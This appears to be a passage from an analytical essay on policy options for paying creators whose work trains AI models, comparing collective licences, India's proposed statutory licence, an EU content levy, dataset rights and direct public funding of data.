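The settlement that Google negotiated with authors and publishers in 2008 shows why a collective may struggle to represent every copyright owner. Google had scanned millions of library books. The settlement would have created a registry to collect money from the sale of out-of-print books, including many whose owners had never come forward. Pamela Samuelson, who with Reichman had criticised the European database right, objected on behalf of academic authors, many of whom wanted people to read their old books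 and cared little about fees. In 2011 a judge rejected the settlement, partly because it would have let Google exploit books without their owners' consent.

Representing contributors to AI training data would be even harder. Songwriters have organisations that keep records of what they wrote and where to send the money, but people who answer questions on forums don't. Even with a complete list of contributors, small payments may not be worth making. If a photographer's share is $2 and it costs $3 to identify her and send the money, the organisation will either keep it or pay it to somebody else.

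Collective licensing helps new compilers because one contract replaces thousands. It also prevents a standoff in which every owner waits for the others to accept a lower price. But a single seller can also charge too much, which is why many countries supervise collective licensing organisations. Whether members produce more depends on how the organisation divides the money. Paying equally for every song rewards a large back catalogue, while paying for contributions to AI output runs into the measurement problems that Keating and colleagues found.

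### A statutory licence

In December 2025 a committee convened by India's industry department proposed a statutory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawful access to. Owners could not refuse, but developers would pay a share of the revenue from their AI systems to a single collecting body, which would distribute it through organisations for each kind of work. A government committee would set the rates. India would have to amend its Copyright Act to adopt the scheme, and the department asked the public for comments. Nasscom, the country's software industry association, dissented and called for a copyright exception that owners could opt out of.

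The committee argued that developers need broad access and creators deserve a share, and that individual bargaining does not reliably provide either. Reichman and Samuelson recommended something similar for databases in 1997. American law has applied the idea to music since 1909, letting anyone record a new version of a published song for a fixed fee without the songwriter's approval.

A songwriter earns the song fee on each copy, so a successful new song brings in more than an old one that nobody records. The Indian proposal would instead put a share of AI revenue into a common pool. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year and owes 2%, or $10 million. If the collecting body spreads that evenly over 20 million works, a writer who finishes another book gains 50 cents a year. The payment would reach more people than private deals do, but it would not encourage them to write more.

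The scheme keeps down the cost of combining data. A developer pays a share of its revenue instead of a fee for each source, so adding a dataset brings no extra charge. A start-up also owes little until it has customers, whereas Ross would have needed a licence before it could test its product. Officials might set the rate badly, however. A developer with thin profits might manage at 2% of revenue, but at 20% it might leave the country or spend less on data made to order.

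Owners who object to AI could protect their work only by restricting access for everyone. A newspaper might put more articles behind a subscription and charge developers for access.

### A levy

Mistral, the French AI developer, called for a European content levy in 2026. In November the think tank Open Future published a detailed version, *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), after consulting Mistral and another developer, Black Forest Labs. Companies that sell access to AI models in the European Union would pay a percentage of that revenue into one fund, wherever they had trained the models. They could then train on all publicly available content without checking for opt-outs.

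Most of the fund would go to creators and rightholders through collecting organisations, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Another fixed share would support libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Creators could not sign away their claims. Research would be exempt, and so would developing and releasing an open-source model. A company that sold access to such a model would still have to pay. Owners could still keep content behind a paywall and license it privately. The levy would not cover systems that look up articles to answer a question.

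Open Future argues that even a well-functioning licensing market cannot cover most of the content in training data, and that private deals leave out small creators and small developers. The market evidence supports this. Developers' interest is also understandable, since a predictable charge would free them from opt-outs and much of the legal risk.

The levy could improve fairness much more than it increases supply. Suppose companies earn €20 billion a year from selling model access in the EU and pay 2%, which raises €400 million. If 70% goes to creators and five million people claim equal shares, each receives €56. Hardly anyone would write a book or build a database for €56. If the fund instead reserved €100 million for grants of €20,000, it could support 5,000 new projects, some of which would not have happened otherwise.

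France already combines the two approaches. It charges a levy on devices and storage media that people use for private copying, and by law a quarter of the money supports activities such as new work, live performance and training for artists. Open Future's fixed share for libraries and archives could similarly pay for scanning and releasing old collections.

Creative Commons would go further towards public funding. It supports a levy for open information but opposes giving creators an individual right to payment. This levy would spend nothing on finding millions of claimants, but a novelist whose books had trained a model would receive nothing directly. It would better suit Wikipedia, whose editors work for free and mainly need someone to maintain the site.

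### A right in datasets

Lawmakers could also give companies that assemble training sets a stronger right in those sets, for the reasons supporters of the database right gave in the 1990s. The EU's Data Act moved in the other direction. The Commission's 2026 consultation covers AI, piracy, performers' pay and research, but does not propose a new right in data.

This proposal would pay the compiler rather than the people who wrote or photographed the material. It would reward new compilation more directly than most of the other proposals, because a new dataset would earn a return. The right would also make it more expensive to build on earlier collections. LAION, for example, started from Common Crawl. If Common Crawl had held an exclusive right and charged for it, LAION would have had to pay or crawl the web itself.

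A stronger database right might lead some companies to publish datasets they now keep secret, though many developers would still rather hide a good training set than sell it. Japan's rule on shared data is a narrower way to address companies' fear of leaks. Europe's data-mining exceptions would further limit the effect of a stronger database right unless compilers opted out.

### Paying for new datasets directly

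Governments, charities and companies can pay people to make or release data without changing anyone's rights. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the shapes of proteins, shows how well this can work. Public money paid for the archive and much of the laboratory work. Researchers received grants before they did the work, so they did not need to sell the data, and leading scientific journals required them to deposit their results. Google DeepMind then trained its AlphaFold 2 system on roughly 170,000 of these structures and largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape.

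Direct funding can also release data that already exists. In 2025 Harvard's library published nearly a million public-domain books as a training set, with financial support from Microsoft and OpenAI. Google had scanned the books years earlier, and the money paid for cleaning, organising and publishing the text, which cost far less than scanning the books again.

A funder can make payment conditional on new work and require its release, so this approach does well on most of the tests. Its weakness is that the funder may choose the wrong things to fund. Officials may pay for data that a company would have made anyway, or overlook a subject that only a few specialists understand. A government can also cut the budget, and a private developer will normally keep the data it commissions to itself. The approach also doesn't pay the millions of people whose work has already trained AI, except those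 the funder hires.

Public funding is also a poor way to choose novels or investigative journalism. A state that finances most reporting could punish a newspaper that criticises it. Direct funding works much better for speech recordings in neglected languages, scientific measurements or worked legal problems, because a buyer can describe the data in advance and check its quality.

### How the proposals compare

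| Proposal | Who is paid | Does payment depend on new work? | Cost of combining datasets | Reaches small contributors? | Release or withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for every use | Owners who can negotiate | Rarely | Rises steeply | Rarely | Reassures some creators; lets owners refuse |
| Exception with opt-out | Owners who opt out and find a buyer | Rarely | Rises mainly for reserved material | Rarely | Keeps most data available; best sources may close |
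| Collective licence | Members, and sometimes non-members | Only if the sharing rule rewards it | Lower than with separate deals | Yes, where good records exist | Opens members' works; others may stay out |
| Statutory licence | Owners, from developers' revenue | Weakly | Does not rise with each source | Possibly, in small amounts | Opens accessible works; may encourage paywalls |
| Levy | Creators and public collections | Only for grants or similar funding | Does not rise with each source | Yes, in small amounts | Opens public works; may encourage paywalls |
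| Right in datasets | Compilers | Partly | Rises | No | May encourage some sales; lets compilers refuse |
| Direct funding | People who make, clean or release data | Yes, if the funder requires it | Falls if the data is open | Only those it hires | Encourages release if the funder requires it |

The answers depend on details that lawmakers could change. For instance, a levy that paid only for recent work would do more to increase supply. A statutory licence that charged per item would raise the cost of large datasets much as private licences do.

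### Where the database evidence applies

The evidence from databases is most useful for judging a new right in datasets, because such a right would also reward people for compiling data. Europe's experience gives lawmakers little reason to expect that the right would greatly increase production. The database evidence is also relevant to payments for forum posts, customer records and similar by-products, which people create for reasons other than payment. The evidence that scientific databases grow by combining earlier ones applies to any rule that requires a separate licence for each source.

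The evidence on databases applies less well to novels, songs and photographs, and this is rightholders' main reply. They can cite the Italian opera study as evidence that creative work responds to copyright, even if the production of telephone directories does not. The European database figures cannot refute evidence of that kind.

Novelists already have the protection that Italian composers gained in 1801, but rightholders can argue that AI reduces its value. If readers can get a passable thriller or a summary of the news from a chatbot, copyright in the original brings in less money, even though the law has not changed. On that view, the relevant comparison is with composers losing their copyright, not gaining a longer term. The New York Times made a similar argument in its lawsuit, saying that AI summaries could remove readers' need to pay for the newspaper.

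There is some evidence of such competition. Dai and colleagues cite a 2026 field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which Google's AI summaries drew visitors away from the publishers whose pages they summarised. But the summaries rely on live web pages, so a payment for training would not address much of the problem. Open Future's levy, for example, leaves the use of live pages to existing law.

A right over training would also do little to protect novelists from AI-written books. Suppose a thriller writer earns $40,000 a year and loses a quarter of it to these books. Refusing to let developers train on her work would not bring back the $10,000, because a model trained on other thrillers would compete with her just as well. A licence like HarperCollins's would pay her about $700 a year. The right could help her much more only if so many authors refused that the models became worse, or if the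 price rose far above what developers have paid. Gans's proposal to compensate creators for proven losses would address the harm more directly.

The headnotes in *Ross* fall between the directory and the novel. Editors use judgment to write them, but Westlaw sells them as part of a huge compilation that it updates constantly. Thomson Reuters has always had copyright in such summaries, so its success shows only that it did not also need a right in the public opinions they summarize. It does not show that the company would pay editors to write headnotes if any competitor could copy them.

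### Payment as a matter of fairness

Many people who want developers to pay for training data would still want this if they learned that payment had no effect on supply. They think it is wrong for a company to earn billions from other people's work without asking them or sharing the proceeds. On this view, a novelist who published in 1990 has as strong a claim to payment as one who published in 2026, although paying for the older book now cannot affect whether it was written.

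President Trump has compared AI training to a person reading books, and said that developers cannot be expected to pay for everything their models learn from. Human writers also learn from earlier authors without sharing their royalties with them. Supporters of payment can reply that somebody usually bought the books a writer read, and that no reader can turn them into millions of pages a day for sale. The comparison is weakest when the AI replaces the work it learned from, as Ross hoped to replace Westlaw.

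Different ideas of fairness lead to different rules. If consent is what matters, creators need to be able to refuse, so a statutory licence or levy is inadequate however much it pays. If the wrong is that developers keep all the profit, creators should get a share of revenue, which a levy can provide without giving them a veto. If the wrong is the harm to people who have lost work, the money should go to them, including illustrators whose pictures no developer copied.

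Fairness also depends on who receives the money and who pays it. Licence fees can enrich a publisher without reaching its authors, which is why Open Future wants to reserve a share for them. Developers may pass the cost of a levy on to their customers, so a student who uses a chatbot could pay a little towards a successful novelist's income. People who answered questions on Stack Overflow have as good a claim to payment as many professional writers, but few of them could prove how much their answers were worth.

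This evidence can help lawmakers decide how to collect payment, but not whether the right share is 1% or 20% of revenue. If they want payment for fairness and do not expect it to increase supply, they have a strong reason to choose a form that does little damage to reuse, such as a share of revenue. If they care most about consent, they must accept that some useful datasets will become more expensive or never get built.
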